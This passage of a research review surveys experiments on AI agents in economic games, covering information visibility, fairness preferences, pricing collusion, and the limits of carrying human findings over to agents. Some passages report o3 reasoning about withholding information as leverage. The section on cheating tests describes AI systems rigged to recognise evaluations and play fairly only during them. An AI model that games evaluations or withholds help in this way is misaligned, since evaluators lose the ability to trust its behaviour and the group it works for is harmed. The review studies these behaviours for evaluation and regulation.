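A selfish seller that used equal output as a focal point would also switch, because with a large enough advantage it earns more at the Nash equilibrium than at any equal output.

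### When less information gives steadier play

Hiding others' choices had the opposite effect on stability in a traffic game. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 GPT-4o agents choose routes for 40 rounds. Some saw only their own past choices, while others also saw how many agents had taken each route. Each comparison kept the feedback on an agent's own results and the format of the record the same.

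One version of the road network had two ordinary routes and a bridge route. At the Nash equilibrium, all 18 agents take the bridge and each has a travel cost of 360, compared with 300 if they split evenly between the ordinary routes. The table gives the average number of agents on the bridge. "Regret" is how much more an agent could have earned on its best route.

| Feedback and format | Agents saw route counts | Agents saw only their own choices |
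|---|---|---|
| Payoff, full transcript | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Payoff, summary | 10.9 | 15.9 |
| Regret, full transcript | 9.9 | 17.5 |
| Regret, summary | 17.4 | 17.7 |

Agents that saw only their own choices came closer to the equilibrium in all four comparisons and changed routes less often. In this game that made them worse off, but the agents that saw more were not necessarily cooperating. In an example record from the two-route version, 13 agents took one route, 17 took the other in the next round, and 14 then took the first again. The agents seem to have switched to whichever route had just been empty.

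This result is compatible with that of Yao and colleagues. In both experiments, agents were unstable when they saw a summary of what a group had done. They were steadier in one experiment when they saw each rival's action, and in the other when they saw nothing about the other agents. But the tasks, models and prompts differed, so this pattern may be a coincidence. The format of the information also mattered. When agents received payoff feedback, replacing the transcript with a summary changed the number of agents on the bridge more than hiding the route counts did.

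How much history agents see may also matter. *The Memory Curse* (2026) gave language-model agents a record of between 0 and 80 past rounds of actions and payoffs, and linked longer recall to weaker cooperative intent.

Extra information can also hinder reinforcement-learning agents. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), agents chose partners for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They found it harder to learn to cooperate when they saw their partner's identity as well as its last action. Other agents often chose the cooperative ones as partners, and these had to learn to retaliate against each defector separately. Agents with records of five or ten actions relied less on identity.

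### Hiding a board of everyone's revenue

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) studied agents that can normally see one another's revenue on a board in the prompt. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each require four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. Agents can request and send pieces at no cost, and they keep a copy of whatever they send. An agent that completes a task adds $10,000 to its own revenue, and the agents that sent it pieces gain nothing. Each agent is told to maximise the group's total revenue.

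Helping takes nothing from the helper, so a selfish agent has no reason to refuse, but an envious agent does because help raises another agent's revenue. If the board provokes rivalry, hiding it should make agents more helpful.

The "limited visibility" condition hid the board. The table shows average results from five runs per condition. Perfect play would complete about 204 tasks. The share of requests answered can exceed 100 percent because it counts help that nobody requested.

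| Model | Tasks, visible | Tasks, limited | Change | Requests answered, visible | Requests answered, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 25.2 | +114% | 77% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 117.1 | +49% | 45% | 58% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 133.0 | +29% | 95% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 118.0 | +26% | 52% | 45% |
| o3 | 34.4 | 42.0 | +22% | 60% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 64.4 | +4% | 66% | 60% |
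| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 161.8 | +1% | 108% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 112.2 | −15% | 88% | 71% |

The gains are clearest for GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini. The gain for o3 and the loss for Claude could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are harder to judge, because an appendix gives their baselines with margins of more than 30 tasks either way.

Yadav and colleagues suggest that comparison with others made some of the weaker models competitive or defensive, while Claude may have used the board to coordinate. The request figures only partly support this. Only GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini answered a larger share of requests under limited visibility. The other five answered a smaller share, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, even though those two completed more tasks. The averages also do not show whether agents refused leaders more often than those who were behind, as envious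 agents would.

A more basic problem is that limited visibility also removed public system messages and each agent's memory of its own earlier thoughts. Goodyear and colleagues' results suggest that a shorter record alone can make an agent's behavior more stable.

Under limited visibility, revenue became more equal for six of the eight models. For GPT-4.1-mini, for example, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.44 to 0.31. This doesn't suggest that the board had encouraged equal shares, but it is only weak evidence that the board caused inequality, because the number of completed tasks also affects how evenly revenue can be divided. Ten agents that complete 12 tasks between them cannot divide the revenue as evenly as ten that complete 25.

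Yadav and colleagues also searched 8,807 of the agents' private thoughts for talk of withholding information or using it as leverage. They found such talk in 39 percent of o3's thoughts and in none of Claude Sonnet 4's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. They warn that a model's reasoning may rationalise its choices without determining them, but they consider the patterns consistent enough to be meaningful.

Another result from Yadav and colleagues supports the warning. When software made all the requests and agents only had to answer them and submit finished tasks, o3-mini reached just 17 percent of the perfect score. They attribute this to withheld or delayed help, yet only 0.1 percent of o3-mini's thoughts contained language about withholding or delaying help.

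### Responding to what others contribute

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, agents always see what every player has contributed. The experiment therefore shows whether agents react to this information, but does not compare visible with hidden contributions. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. Together they must contribute 120 units, or 20 each if split equally. If they fall short, a catastrophe may destroy everything they have kept. Players who contribute less keep more, so agents can easily work out who is ahead.

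In some games, one model played with five programs that followed a fixed rule. The model did not know this and could tell the programs apart only by their recorded contributions. The table gives the model's average total contribution.

| Model | Partners always gave 0 | Partners always gave 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 |
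| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

The visible record clearly affected most models. In games where partners gave a fixed amount, partner type explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. Risk level and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5 percent.

The models did not respond as selfish or envious players would. Contributing nothing was the most profitable choice in both columns, because partners that gave 0 made the target unreachable and partners that gave 4 reached it without help. Qwen contributed most when its partners gave nothing, which left it far behind them for no benefit. Qwen and Grok also kept contributing after the outcome was settled. Poor arithmetic could explain some of this, since the prompt did not show the running total.

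GPT-5.6 Luna's low contribution when its partners are generous does not show a lack of guilt. Once the target is sure to be met, contributing more helps nobody and narrows the payoff gap only by destroying the contributor's own money. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, that makes sense only if the guilt weight (β) is at least 1.

### A proposal for a cleaner test

None of these experiments changed only whether agents could see rivals' payoffs. The following proposed design could do that, and it comes with predictions rather than results.

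Seller A, the agent under test, competes with programs B and C, which together always make 8 units. The price is 16 minus total output and A has no costs, so A earns the most, 16, by making 4 units. The experimenter varies the programs' costs but does not reveal them. If B and C make 4 units each, they each earn 16 with no costs, 8 if they pay 2 per unit, or 24 if they receive a subsidy of 2 per unit. The price and A's own payoff are the same in all three cases.

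A always sees its own payoff. The experimenter independently varies whether A also sees each rival's output and what an extra line shows (nothing, an unrelated number, A's rank, or the rivals' payoffs), which makes eight displays. Varying these separately avoids a weakness of Huck and colleagues' markets with people, which revealed rivals' outputs and profits together. *neuralFOMO* told models whether they were leading or lagging, but they could already see both players' payoffs, so the effect of rank could not be separated from that of payoffs.

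The unrelated number should look like a payoff, so that the experimenter can measure the effect of seeing an extra figure. In another control, the experimenter could tell agents that rivals' payoffs exist but are unavailable, to test whether the mere idea of a comparison changes behavior. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind, which mentions a similarity score without displaying it.

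| Explanation | What A needs to see | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Own profit only | Its own payoff | 4 units under every display |
| Envy and guilt | Rivals' payoffs | With the human averages (α = 0.4, β = 0.3), about 4.6 units when both rivals earn 24 and 3.1 when both earn 8 |
| Wanting to rank first | Rank or payoffs | More output whenever A is behind, however small the gap |
| Copying the top earner | Outputs, plus rank or payoffs | A moves towards the top earner's output |
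| Distraction | Any extra figure | The unrelated number has the same effect as payoffs |

An experimenter could test for copying by having B make 3 units and C make 5. A's best output is still 4, and the experimenter can set costs so that either B or C earns the most. If A copies the top earner, its output would fall toward 3 when B earns the most and rise toward 5 when C does.

Collusion and bargaining over shares require agents that react to each other, so a second stage would replace the non-reacting programs with live agents. If seeing payoffs helps selfish sellers detect cheating, it should matter mainly when outputs are hidden, and it should have no effect in a round the sellers know is the last. If equal profits are a focal point, seeing payoffs should move sellers towards equal profits only when each would earn more that way than at the Nash equilibrium.

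The groups should include copies of one model and mixtures of different models. Some groups also need unequal costs, because copies with equal costs tend to act alike and earn the same, so showing them each other's payoffs reveals little.

Experiments should vary the instructed goal between own profit, the sellers' combined profit, and no stated goal, because instructions can change how some models behave. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 18 units under neutral wording even though there was no risk and contributions were pointless, but 0.3 when the prompt added that only its own cash mattered. Grok barely changed. If a response to rivals' payoffs disappeared in the same way, it would be a default that instructions can override.

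The same displays would also work with reinforcement-learning agents that train only on their own profit. In every condition, agents should know how many rivals they have and keep their own notes, because earlier comparisons changed one of these two things at the same time as visibility.

### What withholding information can achieve

Agents that see nothing of their rivals can still learn about them from their own payoffs. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) study learners that find out after each round what each of their own actions would have earned, but not what the other player did or received. They prove that in some games, these learners cannot learn effectively without also learning something about the other player.

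The proof uses two standards for judging past play. A learner has "no swap regret" if it could not have earned more by replacing every use of one action with another. The more lenient standard compares the learner's total with what it would have earned by repeating a single action in every round. A learner that earns more than any single action would have must have adjusted its choices to what the other player was doing. Hartline and colleagues call this valuable information.

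They illustrate the argument with a learner that has three actions in an environment with two states:

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Second | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the first state lasts 50 rounds and the second lasts another 50.

1. In the first state, the learner must use action 1, because the state might continue and it would regret anything else. It earns 25.
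2. In the second state, it can use action 1 for at most 25 rounds. After that, its total from action 1 would be negative, and it would regret not having used action 3.
3. It must use action 2 in the remaining 25 or more rounds, since action 3 would earn less.

The learner earns at least 25 in total, while repeating any single action for all 100 rounds would have earned at most 0. Its move from action 1 to action 2 therefore reflected the change of state. The full theorem replaces the changing environment with a second learner, which must be "smooth," meaning that it shifts only gradually between actions with almost equal payoffs. For any such pair of learners, there are games in which play never settles into a pattern free of valuable information.

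Hartline and colleagues use this result to criticise rules that try to suppress all implicit communication between pricing algorithms. They count among these the laws that California and New York enacted in 2025 and a bill introduced in the US Congress that year. Their argument is strong against a blanket ban but weaker against a ban on sharing particular figures, because a seller inevitably learns something from its own profits but need not see its rivals'. The theorem also relies on specially constructed games that, as they acknowledge, may not resemble real markets, and having valuable information is not the same as colluding.

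Withholding information can raise prices. In *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (Wang and Ye, 2026), Q-learning sellers were given either full information or none about whether demand was strong or weak. Both groups could see the previous round's prices. In theory, patient sellers that collude perfectly earn a combined 17 per round if they know the state of demand and 16 if they don't. But in the simulations, patient sellers earned more without the information, while impatient ones earned more with it. The information also increased the number of situations in each seller's table from 121 to 484, so part of the difference may be because learning was harder. Adding an unrelated signal that enlarged the table by the same amount would test this.

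Prices can also be high when sellers don't watch each other. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), simple pricing methods lead to prices above the competitive level without threats or punishment. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) describes the approach: firms try random prices, estimate demand as if they were monopolists, and then charge the price that seems most profitable. Hiding rivals' prices from such a seller wouldn't change its prices, because it already ignores them.

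Hartline and colleagues say that competition law in many jurisdictions prohibits only explicit agreements made through overt communication. They favor statistical tests of how algorithms behave in use, and closer scrutiny of shared software suppliers and of services that pool competitors' sensitive data. RealPage, one such service, collects rental data and recommends prices to landlords. Wang and Ye cite evidence that landlords' use of this information can raise rents.

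When there are at least three sellers, total output can show that a seller has increased its output but not which one, whereas individual figures identify the seller to punish. But sellers can keep prices up without individual figures, as Deshpande and Jacobson's five GPT-4 agents did when they saw only total output.

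## How far do findings about human fairness carry over to AI agents?

Most experiments on AI agents described so far use games that economists designed for people. When a person rejects an offer of 20 cents out of a dollar, economists infer that the unfairness bothers them. This inference assumes that the person values money and that nobody has told them what to want. Neither assumption clearly holds for a program, so its rejection of the same offer is not enough to show that unfairness bothers it.

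### The case for borrowing

In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu argue that these games are well suited to testing AI systems. A game fixes what each player can do and what each outcome pays, so an evaluator can change one payoff, role or sentence at a time and see whether choices change. The evaluator can then fit a utility function such as Fehr and Schmidt's, use it to predict choices under new payoffs, and compare it with the functions that fit people. This method, which economists call revealed preference, infers what an agent values from its choices. Chen and colleagues also ask whether the choices stay the same when the description changes but the payoffs do not.

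They propose screening AI systems in this way before companies deploy them:

1. An evaluator picks games that resemble the intended use, such as repeated pricing for an agent that will set prices.
2. The system plays them under many payoffs and wordings, and the evaluator estimates its preferences.
3. The developer may train the system towards a stated utility function.
4. The evaluator tests the system in situations that played no part in the estimates, including simulated markets.
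5. A certificate covers one combination of model version, instructions, tools and domain. It lapses if any of these changes.

The evaluator would need access to the system but not to its code or training data. Under a mild version of the scheme, if a developer passed and its system later caused harm, courts would presume that the developer was not negligent. A stricter version would require insurance for high-impact systems.

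### Training towards a utility function

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried out the measuring and training steps on GPT-4o. One of their games was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's choice. In one version, mutual cooperation paid each player 45, mutual defection paid each 15, and betrayal paid the defector 90 and the cooperator 10. People returned cooperation 15 percent of the time in this version and 50 percent of the time in another where betrayal paid only 80. GPT-4o returned it 90 and 98 percent of the time, respectively.

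Lu and colleagues used these and similar choices to estimate a guilt weight (β) of 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. But the choices barely distinguish guilt from a fixed rule of returning cooperation. In the first version, a player motivated by guilt returns cooperation if β is above 45/80, or 0.56, and the other versions have lower thresholds. Any β above 0.56 therefore predicts the same replies as the rule. A version that paid both players 30 if they cooperated, but 100 to a betrayer and 10 to the other player, would distinguish the two, because returning cooperation would require a β above 0.78.

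Lu and colleagues next trained two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked examples of this game. The selfish version was meant to maximise its own expected payoff. The moral version was meant to give equal weight to that payoff and to what it would earn if the other player followed the same strategy.

Suppose two players move in turn. Each earns 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 90 and the other earns 34. When the selfish type moves second, it defects even if the first player cooperated, because 90 is more than 81. When it moves first, it assumes that 28 percent of people return cooperation and 11 percent cooperate after a defection. It therefore cooperates, because its expected payoff is 47.2 from cooperating and 43.7 from defecting. If both players followed this plan, the first would earn 34 and the second 90, an average of 62. The moral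 type returns cooperation because each player would earn 81 if both followed the same plan but returned cooperation.

| Version | Guilt: target, estimate | Moral weight: target, estimate | Returned cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | None, 0.61 | None, 0.05 | 98% |
| Selfish | 0, 0.22 | 0, 0.17 | 0% |
| Moral | 0, 0.44 | 0.5, 0.41 | 89% |

Training changed behavior a great deal but only partly reached its targets, and the selfish version ended up with about as much estimated guilt as people. In the ultimatum game, which was not in its training examples, this version always rejected an offer of 15 points out of 100, even though rejecting left it with 10. A selfish player would accept, and an envious one would reject only if α were above about 0.07, but the estimated α for this version was slightly negative. The fitted utility function therefore does not explain one of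 its most consistent choices.

The training carried over to a simulated market with two sellers. With a prompt that favored high prices, the original GPT-4o charged the most and the moral version the least. Telling GPT-4o to be selfish or moral worked less well than training, because it remained very cooperative in both roles and its choices still depended little on payoffs.

### Payoffs that buy nothing

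Rejecting an unfair offer costs a person money, but a language model loses only points it can't spend. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o that each point was worth a hypothetical $0.50, and raising the figure to $50 or $5,000 didn't change its choices.

Screening does not depend on what the points mean to the model. A pricing agent that overcharges costs buyers money whether or not the profit matters to it. Payoffs have a clearer role when a reinforcement-learning agent trains on them. In both cases, an evaluator can predict behavior without knowing whether the agent experiences a loss.

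The objection is stronger against claims about motives. Economists measure how much people care about fairness by how much money they will give up for it, which works only if their choices depend on the payoffs. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, checked this in twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In an altered ultimatum game, a responder that rejected an offer received 40 points instead of nothing. Qwen3-8B still accepted every offer, even offers of 10 points. Its choices in the ordinary game therefore can't show how much envy it has, since it would have accepted whatever the payoffs. Lu and colleagues present their own estimates as a summary of behavior with no direct psychological meaning.

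### Games the models have read about

Language models were probably trained on descriptions of the ultimatum game and how people play it, so a model that rejects low offers may be repeating a well-known result. Altering the game so that the responder gets 40 for rejecting helps to test for this. People commonly reject offers below about a third of the total, but a responder in the altered game earns more by rejecting any offer below 40. For offers between these two thresholds, a model repeating the human pattern would accept, while one maximizing its payoff would reject.

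Bin Tareaf gave every model the same offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100. Only one, a small model trained to reason step by step, rejected offers up to 37 and accepted those of 40 or more. Two others moved their cut-offs in the right direction when rejection became worthwhile, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three showed no clear cut-off in the altered game. Qwen3-32B had no cut-off in the ordinary game, but in the altered one it rejected 30 and accepted 33, which Bin Tareaf interprets as the remembered human threshold.

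Guilt could produce the same cut-off. If a responder receives 40 for rejecting an offer and the proposer gets nothing, the responder ends up 40 ahead. A responder with no envy and a β of 0.2 values that outcome at 32, so it would reject 30 and accept 33. Raising the payment for rejection to 60 would help distinguish the two explanations. A responder using a remembered threshold would still reject offers below about a third, while this guilty responder would reject anything below 48.

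Another of Bin Tareaf's games gives better evidence of memory. Players often defect in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned more than defecting. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but still defected in 32 percent of final rounds.

Asking models whether they recognise a game is a poor substitute for such tests, because in Bin Tareaf's study a model's ability to name the game did not predict how it behaved. Reinforcement-learning agents trained from scratch avoid the problem because they are not trained on text.

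A company could also cheat on tests that use familiar games by adding software that recognises a standard test and plays fairly during it. To counter this, Chen and colleagues propose drawing payoffs and descriptions from a very large set, and treating fair play that ignores payoffs as a warning sign. They also want regulators to treat deliberate test detection like the "defeat devices" that let cars cheat on emissions tests. New payoffs should expose software that recognises only the textbook version of a game, but a system that could recognise testing in general might still pass.

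### Wording, language and stakes

As in Tran and Yu's pricing markets, multiplying every payoff by the same number should not change a selfish player's choices. It should not change the choices of a player with Fehr-Schmidt preferences either, because the player's utility from every outcome is multiplied by the same number. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction that choices should not change at all.

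Han and colleagues paired copies of five commercial models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma framed as a police interrogation. Each agent had to keep its penalties low. If both cooperated, each received a penalty of 2, and if both defected, each received 6. If only one defected, it received no penalty and the other received 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and wrote the prompts in five languages. They also told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish." The last two columns show how many percentage points more an agent cooperated when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish.

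| Model | Cooperation, lowest to highest across the ten scales | Effect of the label, all penalties 1 or less | Effect of the label, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22 | +21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% to 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44 | −30 |

None of the five models behaved as predicted, and their behaviour changed in different directions. With the smallest penalties, all five cooperated more when told they were selfish. The size of the scale effect also varied with the language of the prompt, but the translations differed in content too, since the Chinese and Arabic versions described penalties and then asked the agent to maximise a reward.

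Han and colleagues do not identify a cause, but models may sometimes read the penalties as rewards. Cooperating brings an agent 10 or 2, depending on what its partner does, while defecting brings 6 or 0. If models took these numbers for rewards, a selfish agent would cooperate and an agent trying to help its partner would defect. This would explain the reversed labels, but not why the reversal depends on scale in Claude and Gemini.

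People also respond to wording and stakes, so instability alone doesn't distinguish models from people. But Han and colleagues point out that human stake effects are usually modest, tend to run in one direction within a game, and appear mainly when the stakes are large relative to income. By contrast, the changes in the table were responses to amounts of money that were never paid out.

Bin Tareaf's results suggest that models react more often to new content than to a change in format. New content, such as a persona or a moral framing, significantly altered agents' behavior in 56 of 111 comparisons, while presenting the same information in another form did so in only 8 of 71. Some of those eight effects were very large, however. Listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

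An evaluator can deal with this by testing many equivalent versions and reporting the full range of results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares different formats for personas, instructions and memory in the prisoner's dilemma, and calls for this kind of check. If a model's estimated guilt changes as much between two wordings as between two models, the estimate describes the model and prompt together rather than the model alone.

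### Whose goal is it?

Experimenters pay human participants but normally leave them to decide what they want. An AI agent usually gets its goal from its operator, the person or company that deploys it, or from its designer, who sets the goal through the reward. A fair or selfish choice may then follow from that goal. Tewolde and colleagues, for example, told every model to maximise its own points, so selfish choices in their study may follow from that instruction. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, two models that otherwise cooperated in every round never cooperated when given a self-interested persona.

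Chen and colleagues' certificates address this by covering the model together with its instructions. That works for screening, because customers and competitors deal with the whole system, but an operator that rewrites a line of the prompt would need a new test. The certificates don't show what the model would do without instructions. Evaluators also can't rely on the stated goal instead of testing, since Qwen and Grok cooperated more at both small and large scales when told they were selfish.

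### A hundred runs of one model

People in an experiment have different histories, but copies of one model share almost everything except the text they are given. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time to build a game, 18 named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop." In a writing workshop, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission," although nobody had suggested a subject. When each agent in a group was free to build anything impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program.

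Choices in economic games can be just as uniform. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-4B never cooperated in 30 runs and Gemma 2 always did. More runs of either would give a more precise picture of that model but reveal little about language models in general. Statisticians estimate how many independent observations a group of similar ones is worth with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

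where n is the size of the group and ρ is the correlation between its members. If ρ is 0.9, then 100 runs of one model are worth about 1.1 independent observations, while ten runs of each of ten unrelated models are worth about 11. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) takes the broader approach, with 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Its title states the result, which is that the models differ much more in cooperation than in competitive play.

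Similarity also makes some human findings appear to carry over when they have not. In one of Bin Tareaf's games, 24 agents met in pairs and tried to choose the same name from a list of ten. Groups of people settle on a shared name by gradually adjusting to one another. Copies of five models matched from the first meeting, always on the first name in the list. Their groups were recorded as agreeing after 50 meetings, the earliest point the software could record. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, agreement took 75 to 129 meetings. Copies may likewise share equally out of a common habit, with no concern for what the other receives.

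The uniformity matters in its own right if copies of one model will meet in real markets. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in actual use, because they will have different contexts and developers, but still to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

### A warning from studies of animals

Researchers have already looked for human-like fairness in animals. In *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (Brosnan and de Waal, 2003), two capuchin monkeys in neighboring cages exchanged tokens for food. They traded when both received cucumber, but when one received a grape, which monkeys prefer, the other often refused to trade or rejected its cucumber. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* lists later studies that reported similar reactions in other species, including macaques, chimpanzees and dogs.

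Refusing cucumber does not fit the Fehr-Schmidt model, however. Suppose cucumber is worth 1 and the partner's grape is worth 3. A monkey that accepts the cucumber is 2 behind its partner, while one that refuses is 3 behind and has nothing to eat. An inequity-averse monkey should therefore accept, however envious it is. As *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out, rejection reduces inequality in the human ultimatum game but usually increases it in the animal tasks, so the two kinds of refusal may have little in common.

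A monkey may refuse cucumber out of disappointment rather than a sense of unfairness. After seeing a grape, it may expect one, and refuse the cucumber because the experimenter could have given it something better. Researchers can test this by having a machine deliver the food or by removing the other animal. Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues (2023), in *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour*, found that both disappointment and the presence of a partner affected whether macaques refused food.

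A 2024 meta-analysis by Ritov, Völter and colleagues, *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, combined studies in which animals could accept or reject a reward, and found no evidence that the animals were averse to unequal rewards. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* later reported a positive result. After two decades of apparent replications, researchers still disagree about what the original refusals meant.

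A seller's reaction to learning that its rival earned 24 is similarly ambiguous. The seller may be comparing itself with the rival, or it may try something new only because it has learned that 24 is possible. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling some sellers that 24 is attainable without saying that anyone earned it. Another control is to remove the person who benefits from an unequal split. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* describes an experiment in which people rejected unequal offers more often when they came from a human than from a computer, but still rejected many of the computer's. This suggests that even in people, part of the reaction to an unequal offer does not depend on someone else gaining from it.

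### Methods transfer more easily than findings

The altered ultimatum game and the payoff-scaling test show that economists' experimental designs work on AI agents, because each revealed something that an average score would have hidden. Controls for disappointment, memory and order effects also carry over, because they rule out other explanations without assuming that the agent resembles a person.

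Predictions about incentives also carry over to AI agents, as a standard for judging them. An evaluator can use theory to work out what a player with given goals should do when rejecting an offer yields 40, then check whether an agent does it. Lu and colleagues found that two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, played almost exactly as selfish players would.

Human results are much less reliable as forecasts, as Bin Tareaf's comparison of models with people shows.

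| Result in people | Models that matched it |
|---|---|
| First contribution to a common account of about half | 8 of 11 |
| Contribution of about 15% by round 10 | 0 of 11 |
| Average ultimatum offer of about 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Cooperation in 20% to 50% of prisoner's dilemma rounds | 0 of 12 |

The models' contributions often started at levels similar to people's but did not change over the game as people's do. Seven of the eleven models contributed more by the end, and only one contributed less. Allowing players to punish one another raises contributions among people, but it significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare. A rule that promotes cooperation among people could therefore reduce it among agents. These models were small, and larger ones may respond differently, but that would also need testing.

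Even if an AI agent behaved as people do, that would not show that it had human motives. Along with language models, Bin Tareaf tested a simple reinforcement-learning program that learned only from its own payoffs. It cooperated in 42 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds, which is within the human range, while every language model fell outside that range.

Envy and guilt weights are the findings that carry over least well. Even for a single model, they depend on how they are measured. Lu and colleagues put GPT-4o's envy weight at 0.04, far below their figure of 0.16 for people, but in Chen and colleagues' account of the same research it is 0.18, slightly above the human figure. Before using such a weight in a new setting, a researcher would have to show that it predicts choices under payoffs and wordings that were not used to estimate it. Abels and colleagues' weights predicted choices in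 one social dilemma when estimated from another, but not when estimated from simple choices about dividing money.
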